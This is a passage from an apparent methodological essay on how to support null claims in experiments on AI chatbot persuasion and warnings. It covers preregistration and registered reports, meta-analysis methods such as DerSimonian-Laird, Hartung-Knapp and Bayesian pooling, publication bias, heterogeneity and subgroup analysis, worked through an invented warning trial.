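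Registered reports contain far more null findings than other articles. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports in psychology with the first in 152 ordinary articles. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. In a smaller comparison in sport science, *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found support for 54% of hypotheses in ten registered reports and 79% in 59 ordinary articles. For first hypotheses alone, the figures were 70% and 86%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

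Ordinary preregistration seems to make less difference. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, also on sports science, reports support for about 45% of hypotheses in preregistered studies and 56% in other studies. These comparisons are all observational. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would raise the share of null results even if the format had no effect. Failing to find support for a hypothesis also doesn't establish that there is no effect.

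Registered reports are becoming available to more researchers who study AI. *Nature* once accepted them only in cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences, but now accepts them in every discipline it covers, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. In the journal's first completed registered report, researchers altered the social media feeds of 2,000 people for eight weeks. One finding was that some changes showed people less divisive material without reducing their enjoyment, and the absence of a reduction is a null claim.

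### How common preregistration is and how closely researchers follow it

A few years ago, preregistration was rare in research on how people use computers and AI. *Perspectives from India* (2023) cites a survey of 93 papers published by the ACM, a computing society, in 2021 and 2022. None was preregistered, and only one used an openly available dataset. Collins got a similar impression from reading the literature, and found open data in fewer than 10% of papers on people working with AI. When Collins emailed researchers to ask for their data and materials, about a fifth sent them within a day and most never replied.

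Some studies never become public. Of the 16 experiments that Paskov and colleagues covered in their interviews, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If companies test warnings and publish only the trials whose results suit them, readers cannot correct for the unpublished trials without a public list of all the trials that began.

Some recent papers are careful exceptions. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) preregistered three of its four studies and lists every departure from the plans. It labels the remaining study exploratory, although that study repeated a registered design with only one change to the chatbot's instructions. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), an experiment on how people understand AI alerts under time pressure, has a table showing how every analysis relates to the registration.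 Its exclusion rules differed from the registered ones, so the researchers repeated the main analyses on the samples specified in the plan and reached the same conclusions. They also report that one effect ran in the opposite direction from their prediction.

The clearest counts of how often researchers follow their preregistered plans come from other fields, and the rates are low. The Transmitter's *Null and noteworthy* describes an audit of brain-wave research that found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports. Only 92 had led to published papers, and 15 of those (16%) fully followed their plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole et al., 2024) found that about 2% of publications were preregistered. Of those examined closely, 28% either kept to the analysis plan or disclosed every deviation, and many plans were too vague to constrain the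 analysis much. A registration therefore protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. *RegCheck* (2026) describes a software tool for this comparison.

### What a registration cannot fix

Preregistering an ordinary significance test does not make it a test of the claim that an intervention has no effect. If the team in the original invented trial had preregistered its test against zero and followed the plan, readers would know that nobody had searched for the result, but the result would still be inconclusive.

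Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, illustrate the problem and a partial fix. Groups of three people and one bot played ten rounds of a game in which each player could give up to 100 tokens to a shared fund. The researchers told some groups that the bot was an AI and others that it was human. They had preregistered a prediction that people would cooperate less with an AI, but found no significant difference among 236 participants. They then ran an equivalence test, which rejected differences of 5 tokens or more in either direction (about 0.24 standard deviations). They state that they had preregistered neither the test nor the margin.

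They had also planned to base the sample size on the effect in a pilot study, but dropped this because the pilot effect was close to zero and would have required an enormous sample. Basing the sample size on the margin would have avoided this problem. For a simple comparison of averages, a margin of 0.24 needs about 300 people per label, but the study had only 114 for one label and 122 for the other. The data do exclude effects larger than about 4 tokens, and this result does not depend on the late margin.

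A team can also preregister a poor design, with a tiny label, an insensitive question and a generous margin, and then follow it exactly. Bryan and colleagues conclude that preregistration does not adequately address the flexibility behind misleading failures to replicate. Maziarz argues in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* that even ideal preregistration would not change scientists' incentives or make their results less fragile. Both objections are good reasons to have outsiders review the margin and the checks before the trial starts, and to have a different team repeat the trial.

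## Combining a few small studies

Suppose two other teams repeat the invented trial with the same warning, scale, number of people and adjustment for earlier attitudes. The estimated benefits in the three trials are −1.5, 1.0 and 3.5 points, each with a standard error of 1.85. The 90% interval in the third trial runs from 0.5 to 6.5 points, which includes benefits well above the 5-point margin. But because no estimate differs significantly from zero, someone could still report that three studies in a row found no protection.

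A meta-analysis combines such estimates into one average, which is usually more precise than any single trial. This helps support a null claim, because an equivalence test needs a narrow interval. But the interval's correct width depends on how much the warning's true effect varies between studies, and three studies provide very little information about that.

### One true effect or several

The common-effect model, also known as the fixed-effect model, assumes that the warning has the same true benefit in every trial and that the estimates differ only by chance. If trial i has estimate yᵢ and standard error sᵢ, then

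pooled benefit = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²

standard error = 1/√(Σwᵢ).

A trial with four times as many people has half the standard error and therefore four times the weight.

The random-effects model allows the true benefit to differ between trials, usually assuming that the true benefits follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the between-study spread. An estimate can then differ from the average true benefit because of chance within the trial or because the warning worked unusually well or badly there, so each trial's weight becomes 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). This reduces the advantage of large trials. If τ is 1.7 points, a trial four times the size of the invented one would get only about 1.7 times its weight.

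Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook for reviewers at the medical research organisation Cochrane, that identical effects across studies are generally implausible unless the intervention has no effect at all. A team that chooses the common-effect model, which assumes identical effects, because it believes the warning does nothing has therefore assumed part of what it wants to show.

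### The three trials, step by step

Under the common-effect model, each trial has a weight of 1/1.85², or 0.2922. The weights are equal, so the pooled benefit is the plain average, (−1.5 + 1.0 + 3.5)/3 = 1.0 point. The standard error is 1/√0.8766, or 1.07. The 90% interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.07, which runs from −0.8 to 2.8 points.

The random-effects model needs an estimate of τ. The oldest common method, by DerSimonian and Laird, starts by measuring how much the estimates disagree:

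Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled benefit)² = 0.2922 × (6.25 + 0 + 6.25) = 3.652.

If the true effects were identical, Q would average k − 1, where k is the number of trials, so here it would average 2. The method attributes the excess to real differences. In the form given in the online textbook chapter *Meta-analysis*,

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ) = 1.652 / (0.8766 − 0.2922) = 2.83,

with any negative result set to zero. The estimated spread is √2.83, or 1.68 points. Each estimate now has a variance of 1.85² + 2.83 = 6.25, so the pooled standard error is √(6.25/3), or 1.44. The interval is 1.0 ± 1.645 × 1.44, from −1.4 to 3.4 points.

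This calculation treats 1.68 as the true spread. The Hartung-Knapp method, which Sidik and Jonkman proposed independently, allows for error in that figure in two ways. First, it multiplies the standard error by √q, where

q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − pooled benefit)² / (k − 1),

using the random-effects weights. Here q = (12.5/6.25)/2 = 1, so the standard error stays at 1.44. Second, the method replaces 1.645 with the corresponding value from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.92 for three trials. The interval becomes 1.0 ± 2.92 × 1.44, from −3.2 to 5.2 points.

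As with a single trial, the data rule out an average benefit of 5 points if the upper end of the pooled 90% interval is below 5.

| Method | 90% interval | p-value against a 5-point benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | −0.8 to 2.8 | 0.0001 |
| DerSimonian-Laird | −1.4 to 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Hartung-Knapp | −3.2 to 5.2 | 0.055 |

The same three trials therefore support a null claim under two methods but not under the third. A team that chooses the pooling method after seeing this table could pick the one that gives the conclusion it wants, so the method should be preregistered along with the margin. A successful test applies only to the average effect. The warning could still remove more than 5 points in some settings, which is why researchers also report prediction intervals.

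### Why a few studies reveal so little about the spread

The estimated spread of 1.68 points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0 to 15.6 points by the standard Q-profile method. If the true spread were at the upper end, the warning would eliminate the chatbot's influence in some studies and double it in others.

The estimated spread of true effects across trials is often exactly zero even when the true effects differ. If the true spread were 3 points and every trial had a standard error of 1.85, DerSimonian-Laird would estimate the spread as zero in about 40% of two-trial pools, 24% of three-trial pools and 7% of six-trial pools. When the estimate is zero, the random-effects analysis becomes a common-effect analysis, and its interval is too narrow.

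Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is a newer way to estimate the spread. It finds the value of τ that best explains the differences among the estimates, while allowing for the average being estimated from the same data. *Introduction to new random-effects methods in RevMan* (Veroniki and McKenzie, 2024), a presentation about Cochrane's review software, includes a meta-analysis of acupuncture for period pain in which the estimated τ² is 1.43 with DerSimonian-Laird and 2.82 with REML. It favours REML but notes that both methods tend to underestimate the spread when there are very few studies.

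Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases*, simulated pools resembling trials of a drug for children with liver transplants. The true spread between trials was at least what they class as substantial, but DerSimonian-Laird estimated it as zero in 52% of three-trial pools and 33% of six-trial pools. REML did so in 45% and 26%. REML is a modest improvement that matters less than the choice of interval. It makes no difference in the invented example, because the two methods agree whenever all the trials have the same standard error.

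### How often the intervals mislead

*The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) simulated meta-analyses of treatments with an average effect of zero. A test at the 5% level should find a significant effect in 5% of them. The table gives the highest false-positive rate across simulations in which real differences between trials made up 25% to 90% of the variance in the estimates.

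| Trials | DerSimonian-Laird, equal sizes | DerSimonian-Laird, one trial ten times larger | Hartung-Knapp, equal sizes | Hartung-Knapp, one trial ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 30.9% | 5.4% | 9.2% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 22.1% | 5.6% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 12.7% | 14.5% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 10% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 20 | 6.6% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 7.2% |

An interval that is too narrow produces false claims that a treatment works, and also false claims that it doesn't. Suppose the warning's average benefit is exactly 5 points, with a true spread of 3 points across trials. With three trials like the invented ones, an equivalence test would lead us to wrongly dismiss the warning 19% of the time with a common-effect model, 10% with DerSimonian-Laird and 5% with Hartung-Knapp.

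Hartung-Knapp achieves this accuracy with wide intervals. The next table shows its chance of ruling out a 5-point average benefit when the true average is zero and each trial has a standard error of 1.85.

| Trials | Same true effect everywhere | True spread of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 25% |
| 3 | 89% | 49% |
| 5 | Over 99% | 83% |

One adjusted trial analysed alone has an 85% chance of success, so two more trials barely increase that chance if the effect is the same everywhere. However, the pooled claim is broader because it concerns warnings across studies like these, not just the first team's chatbot and participants.

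Hartung-Knapp intervals can also be too narrow when the estimates happen to agree closely, because q is then far below 1. A modified version prevents this by replacing q with 1 whenever q is below 1. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend it when there are few studies and their precision varies. In their example of three studies of a genetic variant in childhood arthritis, the estimated spread was zero and q was 0.31, so the ordinary Hartung-Knapp interval excluded zero effect, while the modified one included it. In the three-trial example about the warning, q is exactly 1, so the modification changes nothing.

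### Adding outside knowledge about the spread

A Bayesian analysis can avoid relying on a single poor estimate of τ. It calculates the pooled result for every possible spread, then averages the results, giving more weight to spreads that fit both the data and a prior distribution. For the three invented trials, with a flat prior on the average benefit, the weight for each τ is proportional to

prior(τ) × (1/v) × exp(−6.25/v), where v = 1.85² + τ².

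The prior should be weakly informative, ruling out absurd spreads without strongly favouring any plausible one. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the right half of a bell curve centred on zero. In *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) explain that no single scale suits every difference in averages, because the scale depends on the units. They suggest choosing it by asking how far apart the true effects of different studies could plausibly be.

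For the warning, a half-normal prior with a scale of 2.5 points seems reasonable. Under this prior, the true benefit in a study will usually lie within about 5.5 points of the average, which is already a wide range given that the chatbot moves people by only 10 points. Röver and colleagues also relate the spread, τ, to the value of past evidence. If τ were 2.5 points, we would learn no more about the warning's effect in a new trial from an unlimited number of huge earlier trials than from about 220 participants in the new trial itself.

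With this prior, the pooled 90% interval runs from about −1.7 to 3.7 points, and the probability of an average benefit of at least 5 points is 1.3%. Doubling the prior's scale to 5 points widens the interval to about −2.5 to 4.5 and raises the probability to 3.7%. A flat prior on the spread raises it to about 13%. The null claim therefore holds for anyone who thinks the warning's effect is unlikely to vary by more than about 10 points, but the three trials alone cannot establish that.

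In simulations by Friede and colleagues, the Bayesian approach was a good compromise between coverage and interval length. With three trials, 95% intervals contained the true average 91.7% of the time with DerSimonian-Laird, 94.2% with the Bayesian approach using the narrower of two half-normal priors, and 99.9% with modified Hartung-Knapp. The modified Hartung-Knapp intervals were more than twice as long as the Bayesian ones. The Bayesian coverage depends on a prior that suits the simulated variation between trials, and a prior that is too narrow would make the intervals too short again.

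### Why two studies are a special case

The Hartung-Knapp method uses a t distribution, which has only one degree of freedom when there are two trials. The multiplier is then 6.3 for a 90% interval and 12.7 for a 95% interval, instead of the normal distribution's 1.645 and 1.96. Suppose two trials of the warning find benefits of 0 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 1.85. The 90% common-effect interval runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points, and the 90% Hartung-Knapp interval runs from −5.3 to 7.3. The Hartung-Knapp interval includes a 5-point benefit, even though the trial that found no benefit would rule one out by itself.

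If the benefits were 0.9 and 1.1 points, the Hartung-Knapp interval would shrink to between 0.4 and 1.6 points. It would exclude zero, even though each trial alone is compatible with a benefit of anywhere from about −2 to 4 points. The modified Hartung-Knapp interval would run from −7.3 to 9.3 points, which includes almost any effect a warning could have.

The same thing happens with real drugs. In *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) pooled two trials of a transplant drug that had each found a significant benefit. The Hartung-Knapp interval for the odds ratio, which is 1 when a drug has no effect, ran from about 0 to 129. For a gout drug, two very similar estimates gave a Hartung-Knapp interval narrower than the standard one. Friede and colleagues recommend Bayesian pooling with a plausible prior when two studies may have different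 true effects. A flat prior on the spread of true effects cannot be used here because it needs at least three studies to give a valid posterior.

### What Cochrane now advises

Cochrane's software uses REML by default to estimate the spread. It prompts reviewers to use Hartung-Knapp when there are more than two studies and the estimated spread is above zero. Deeks and colleagues advise reviewers with two or three studies to compare the standard and Hartung-Knapp intervals, because the standard interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the spread and the Hartung-Knapp interval may exaggerate it. They also warn against choosing between the common-effect and random-effects models with a significance test for differences between studies. In the invented example, that test gives p = 0.16, which many people would wrongly take to mean that the spread is zero.

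Others favour Hartung-Knapp more strongly. The tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* recommends it as the primary method. *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2017) considers it a suitable replacement for the standard method but recommends reporting conventional results alongside it.

Cochrane's advice needs some adapting for claims of no effect. Deeks and colleagues discuss three studies that all show a benefit, where the Hartung-Knapp interval is so wide that it includes large harm. They suggest that the standard interval might be preferable, because the wider one could lead reviewers to dismiss an effective treatment. In an equivalence test, the narrower interval carries that risk. A team that wants to claim that a warning doesn't work should therefore use Hartung-Knapp as its main test for three or more studies and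 run a Bayesian analysis as well. If the answer depends on the prior, the team should call the result inconclusive.

The opposite applies to a team that relies on a non-significant pooled result, because a wider interval makes "no effect" easier to report. IntHout and colleagues reanalysed 689 Cochrane meta-analyses and found that 79 of the 315 significant results (25%) stopped being significant with Hartung-Knapp, which does not mean that those 79 treatments were ineffective.

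### Estimates that are not independent

All these formulas assume that each estimate comes from a separate study. Suppose one team tests three warnings against the same unwarned group, with 200 people in each of the four arms. The team gets three estimates, each with a standard error of 1.85, but if the unwarned people happen to move unusually little, all three warnings will look less effective.

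Treating the three estimates as independent gives the pooled benefit a standard error of 1.07. The correct figure is 1.85 × √(½ × (1 + 1/3)), or 1.51, so the 90% interval should be about 40% wider. The three comparisons provide as much information as 1.5 independent trials. Adding more warnings cannot bring the standard error below 1.31 unless the team also recruits more unwarned people.

Sharing a control group also makes the estimates agree more closely than independent ones would, so the between-study spread looks smaller than it is. The Hartung-Knapp adjustment does not fix this, because it bases uncertainty on how much the estimates disagree. The team can combine the warned arms into one group before comparing them with the control group, or use a model that includes the correlation between estimates.

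Counting topics as separate studies creates a similar problem. If 400 people each discuss ten topics with a chatbot, the experiment yields ten estimates of the warning's benefit, and entering them as ten studies reduces the Hartung-Knapp multiplier from 2.92 to 1.83. Because the estimates share the same people, chatbot and wording, they can show how the benefit varies across topics but not across chatbots or samples. For a claim about warnings in general, the experiment should contribute one estimate, with a standard error that accounts for repeated answers from the same people.

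### Pooling the studies in one paper

Researchers often run several small studies and pool them in the same paper. This internal meta-analysis can reveal an effect that each study was too small to detect. In one paper, only two of 18 studies were significant, but the pooled effect was d = 0.22 (p < 0.001). Supporters argue that pooling also encourages researchers to publish their non-significant studies, since those studies can still contribute to a convincing pooled result.

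In *99% Impossible*, Vosgerau, Simonsohn and colleagues (2019) argue that combining studies this way is invalid if researchers have been even slightly selective. Averaging studies tends to cancel out chance errors, but not a small bias that runs in the same direction in each study. In one of their simulations, the true effect is zero, and a researcher runs two analyses in each of 20 studies and reports the more favourable one. None of the 20 results is significant, but the pooled effect is d = 0.20 with p = 0.005. Selection that raises the false-positive rate of one study to 8% raises the rate for a pool of ten studies to 83%.

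Leaving out whole studies has a similar effect. If researchers run eight studies and pool the best five, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 19%, even if every study had a single planned analysis. Vosgerau and colleagues therefore reject the argument that publishing some of the failed studies is better than publishing none. Researchers are likely to publish the failed studies with the most favourable results and find good reasons to call the others badly designed.

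The same arithmetic applies to researchers who hope for a null result. Suppose the warning truly removes 5 points. In each study, a team runs two analyses whose estimates correlate at 0.5 and reports the smaller benefit. A single study then wrongly rules out a 5-point benefit about 9% of the time. For a common-effect pool, the rate is about 15% with three studies and 34% with ten. In the three-trial example, if the researchers found a reason to exclude the trial with the 3.5-point benefit, the pooled benefit would fall from 1.0 to −0.25 points and the estimated spread from 1.68 to zero. The upper limit of the DerSimonian-Laird interval would fall from 3.4 to 1.9 points.

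A reviewer of *99% Impossible* objected that researchers might search each study for a significant result but return to their original analysis if they found none, which would distort the pooled result less than keeping a more favourable one. Vosgerau and colleagues reply that someone who wants a particular answer is unlikely to abandon a favourable analysis just before pooling. That seems right for most teams, although nobody knows how often researchers do either.

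The objection is to selection, so planning the pooled analysis in advance can address it. Vosgerau and colleagues accept an internal meta-analysis if the team preregisters every study, follows those plans in all essential respects, and decides which studies to include before running any of them. Projects in which many laboratories run the same experiment usually meet these conditions.

A team without such a plan can require every study to rule out the margin separately. If the warning does nothing, three adjusted trials would all rule out the margin about 62% of the time. If it removes 5 points in each, all three would wrongly rule out the margin only about once in 8,000 attempts. This standard is demanding, but small biases are much less likely to produce a false success under it than under a pooled test.

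### When the missing studies were the interesting ones

When published studies from different teams are pooled, the result depends on which studies were published, and none of the teams controls that. Journals have traditionally preferred positive results, which makes interventions look more effective than they are. But when most people expect a warning to work, a study that finds it useless may be more surprising and easier to publish.

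Suppose many teams run the adjusted trial and the warning's true effect is to remove 2 points. If journals published only trials that found a significant benefit, the average published estimate would be about 4.6 points. If they published only trials that ruled out a 5-point benefit, it would be about 0.5 points. Pooling either set could give a very precise estimate that is still wrong by more than 1 point, and adding more studies selected in the same way would not correct the error.

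Both preferences may operate, at different journals or in different years, and a handful of studies is too few to tell reliably which is stronger. Deeks and colleagues warn that random-effects pooling can make such bias worse because it gives relatively more weight to small studies, whose results are often the most distorted.

Most statistical corrections for publication bias aim to remove an excess of positive results, so they could push the estimate further from the truth if the missing studies were the ones that found a benefit. The blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticises one popular Bayesian correction for pulling estimates towards zero through its prior and the weight it gives to models with no effect. It argues that a corrected estimate near zero is not, by itself, evidence that an effect is absent. Pooling every trial that was registered before its results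 were known, published or not, would be safer.

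## When the average is near zero but effects differ

A warning can have an average benefit near zero even when its effects vary a lot. The effect can differ between people in the same study, and between studies because teams use different wordings, AI models, topics and participants.

### Benefits and harms that cancel out

Suppose half of the people in the invented trial become more careful when they read the warning. The other half take the warning as a sign that the company is being honest and trust the chatbot more.

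| Average shift in points | Unwarned | Warned | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half who become careful | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Half who become trusting | 10 | 14 | −4 |
| Everyone | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With 2,000 people per arm and an estimate of zero, the 90% interval would run from −1.3 to 1.3 points, so the trial would easily rule out an average benefit of 5 points. But the warning changed everyone's shift by 40%. A company that would not accept a 2-point increase in persuasion would want to know about the second half, and it could not detect them from the average or its interval.

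It would be a coincidence if benefits to some people exactly cancelled harms to others. Deeks and colleagues note that medical treatments rarely help one group and harm another, though it is not unusual for them to help some groups more than others. A more likely case is a warning that removes 4 points for a quarter of people and does nothing for the rest, for an average benefit of only 1 point.

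### How far the studies disagree

The pooled analysis used the statistic Q, also known as Cochran's Q, to help estimate the between-study spread (τ). Q also provides a test of whether the true effects are identical. If they are, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For the three trials, Q was 3.65 and p was 0.16.

That result is weak evidence about whether the effects agree, because the test has low power with so few trials. If the true spread were 3 points, Q would be significant in only 44% of three-trial pools.

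A second measure, I², is the percentage of the variation among the estimates that comes from real differences and not from chance:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 1.65 / 3.65 = 45%.

I² depends on the size of the trials as well as on how much their effects differ, though people often read it as the amount of disagreement alone. In the next table, the spread stays at 1.7 points and only the number of people changes.

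| People per arm | Standard error of each trial | I² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.85 points | 8% |
| 200 | 1.85 points | 45% |
| 800 | 0.93 points | 77% |

The warning's effect varies by the same amount in each row, yet on Cochrane's rough scale for I², the first value "might not be important" and the last can count as "considerable". *Interpreting Heterogeneity Beyond I2 in Meta-Analysis* notes that the scale's bands overlap and recommends also reporting τ and a prediction interval. Readers can compare τ directly with the margin because both are in points.

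A prediction interval estimates where the true benefit in a new, similar trial would lie. It combines the spread with the uncertainty about the average. With Cochrane's formula, the 90% interval for the three trials is

1.0 ± 2.92 × √(τ² + SE²) = 1.0 ± 2.92 × √(2.83 + 2.08),

or about −5.5 to 7.5 points. The next team could therefore find that the warning removes three quarters of the chatbot's influence or increases it by half.

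The multiplier of 2.92 is the same as in the Hartung-Knapp interval. An older version of the formula, which *pimeta* (2021) describes, uses k − 2 degrees of freedom instead of k − 1. This raises the multiplier to 6.31 and widens the interval to about −13 to 15 points.

According to *pimeta*, even the older version was accurate in simulations only with more than 25 studies and at least moderate disagreement between them. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis* (2018) found that it could be too narrow when there were few studies. Newer methods do better. In *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method*, Kronthaler and Held (2025) report that their 95% intervals usually contain the true effect as often as they should once there are more than three studies. Deeks and colleagues encourage using prediction intervals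 when there are about five or more studies.

With more studies, the width of the interval for the average shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval cannot be narrower than the real spread of effects across settings. Suppose hundreds of trials established that the average benefit is 1 point and the spread is 3 points. The warning would still reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness by 5 points or more in about 9% of settings, and would increase it in about 37%.

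*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared AI with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so on average the two were almost equally persuasive. But I² was 76%. Together with the sample sizes, that implies a spread of about 0.10 and a 95% prediction interval from roughly −0.21 to 0.25. Depending on the setting, either humans or AI could be more persuasive by 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 5 points in the invented trial. The average is therefore a poor forecast for any particular chatbot.

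### Why subgroup tests are weak in both directions

A team that suspects the warning helps some people more than others can test for an interaction, a difference between the effects in two groups. This takes far more people than testing the average effect. Each group contains only half the sample, and the estimate of the difference combines the errors from both, so its standard error is twice that of the average effect.

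The number of extra people the team needs depends on the size of the difference. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, assumes by default that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. The table applies the post's reasoning to a warning that removes 5 points on average. An ordinary test needs 393 people per arm to detect that average effect with 80% power.

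| Benefit in the two halves | Difference | People per arm for 80% power | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 points | 10 points | 393 | 1 |
| 7.5 and 2.5 points | 5 points | 1,570 | 4 |
| 6.25 and 3.75 points | 2.5 points | 6,280 | 16 |

With only 393 people per arm, the team would have about a 10% chance of detecting the 2.5-point difference. Statistically significant estimates would average about 8.6 points, more than three times the true difference.

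A team needs even more people to show that a warning already known to work in one group does less in another. According to the blog Data Colada, if the benefit is 70% smaller in the second group, a study that needed 100 people to find the original effect needs 800 to find the difference.

Even the complete reversal in the earlier example is hard to detect. The effect differs by 8 points between the two halves, and the team would have to know in advance which people belong to which half. Even then, with 200 people per arm, it would have only a 36% chance of detecting the difference, and it would need about 610 per arm for an 80% chance.

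A non-significant interaction is therefore poor evidence that a warning fails equally for everyone. Equal failure is also a null claim, so it needs its own margin. Ruling out a 5-point difference in the warning's effect between two equal halves of the sample, in either direction, takes about 1,700 people per arm.

Running many subgroup tests also raises the chance of finding a false difference. If no real differences exist, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of producing at least one false difference, and ten tests have a 40% chance. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* simulated medical trials with one real subgroup difference and three irrelevant characteristics. Across the scenarios, the trials detected the real difference 6% to 18% of the time and at least one false difference about 14% of the time. A significant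 subgroup difference in such a trial would therefore be weak evidence of a real one.

*The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* reports that some researchers now use a significance threshold of 0.10 for interaction tests because the tests miss so many real differences, while others want one stricter than 0.05 because trials run so many of these tests. Loosening the threshold reduces missed differences but increases false positives, and tightening it does the reverse. It is better to name one or two groups in advance and report the estimated difference in effect with its confidence interval.

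Many researchers skip the interaction test and compare p-values instead. Suppose the original invented trial had found a benefit of 8 points among regular chatbot users (p = 0.02) and 3 points among occasional users (p = 0.40), with half of the sample in each group. The difference between the groups is 5 points with a standard error of 5 (p = 0.32), so the trial would not show that the warning protects only regular users, even though only their result is statistically significant. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, cites a survey in which 35 of 50 trial reports included subgroup analyses, and only 42% of those used a test of interaction.

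Comparing groups of studies has the same weaknesses, and nobody randomly assigned people to studies, so a study with a newer model may also have used different topics and participants. Hölbling and colleagues tested the AI model, the conversation format and the domain separately, and none explained a statistically significant share of the disagreement between studies. A statistical model combining all three explained 82% of the variance, but it fitted five coefficients to only 12 estimates. In it, the older GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than GPT-4, the reverse of the simple comparison. They warn that the combined model may be overfitted, meaning that it may describe chance features of these studies. Deeks and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for each characteristic in such an analysis, so five coefficients would need about 50.

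### Looking for variation without naming the subgroups

If a warning affects everyone equally, it moves the whole distribution of shifts without changing its width. A different standard deviation in the warned arm therefore suggests that the effect varies, and researchers can check for this without knowing which people benefit. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, applied this idea to a trial of online therapy for depression. After four months, scores had a standard deviation of 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without it, and most of the tests gave p-values between 0.05 and 0.07. Much of the gap disappeared when they adjusted for how depressed people were at the start, which fits the original trial's finding that therapy helped the most depressed people most.

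This check has almost no power for the warning. If the warning removes 4 points for half of the people and adds 4 for the rest, regardless of how persuadable they are, the variance rises by 16, from 625 to 641. The standard deviation then grows from 25 to 25.3 points. Detecting that increase with 80% power would take about 49,000 people per arm.

Equal variances would not prove that the effects are equal either. If Y is a person's shift without the warning and c is the amount by which the warning changes it, then

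variance with the warning = Var(Y) + Var(c) + 2 Cov(Y, c).

The last term can cancel the second. In this example, that happens if the correlation between Y and c is only −0.08, which means the warning works slightly better on people who are easier to persuade. Answers that pile up at the end of the scale, or people who ignore the warning, can also cause a difference in variance. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* reasonably treats the comparison as a screening test and recommends measuring the same people repeatedly where the design allows.

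Repeated conversations are much more informative because they let researchers compare each person's responses with and without the warning. Suppose a person's shifts vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 18 points. If each person had ten warned and ten unwarned conversations, about 340 people would be enough to detect the same 4-point variation. But lingering wariness would again be a problem, and few volunteers will argue with a chatbot 20 times.

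Variation between topics is easier to study, since each participant can discuss a different one. But few people then discuss each topic. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr spread 1,500 people over 60 policy issues and three arms, which left about eight people per issue in each arm. With a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error for each issue's estimate would be about 12 points. Even if disclosing the chatbot's purpose removed 6.8 points on every issue, the raw estimates would suggest that it backfired on about 17 of the 60.

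Partial pooling reduces this noise by pulling each issue's estimate towards the overall average. The estimate keeps a share τ²/(τ² + s²) of its distance from the average, where τ is the true spread between issues and s is the estimate's standard error. If τ were 3 points, that share would be about 6%, so a raw estimate of a 10-point harm would become a benefit of 5.8 points.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report that the partially pooled estimates showed a protective effect on all 60 issues. This is weaker evidence of consistency than it sounds, because partial pooling pulls each issue's estimate toward the average. With a spread of 3 points, an issue's raw estimate would have to show a harm of more than 110 points for its pooled estimate to change sign. Partial pooling gives better estimates for individual issues, but the estimated spread and its interval are a better guide to whether the disclosure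 works on every issue.

### How far a null claim reaches

A trial of one warning can support the claim that this wording, on this model, with these people, removes less than 5 points. The claim that warnings do not work is broader, because it covers wordings, models and people that the trial did not include. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed made the same point about studies of AI misuse, saying that finding no effect on one pathway does not rule out the pathways that nobody studied.

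Suppose 1,000 people see one warning, 1,000 see none, and the analysis adjusts for earlier attitudes as before. The standard error for that warning's benefit is 0.83 points. If the benefit varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error for the average benefit across wordings is √(0.83² + 2²), or 2.2 points. The team cannot estimate this extra uncertainty from its own data because it tested only one wording. If it divided the 1,000 warned people among 20 wordings, the standard error for the average would fall to 0.94 points, and the team could estimate how much the benefit varies between wordings.

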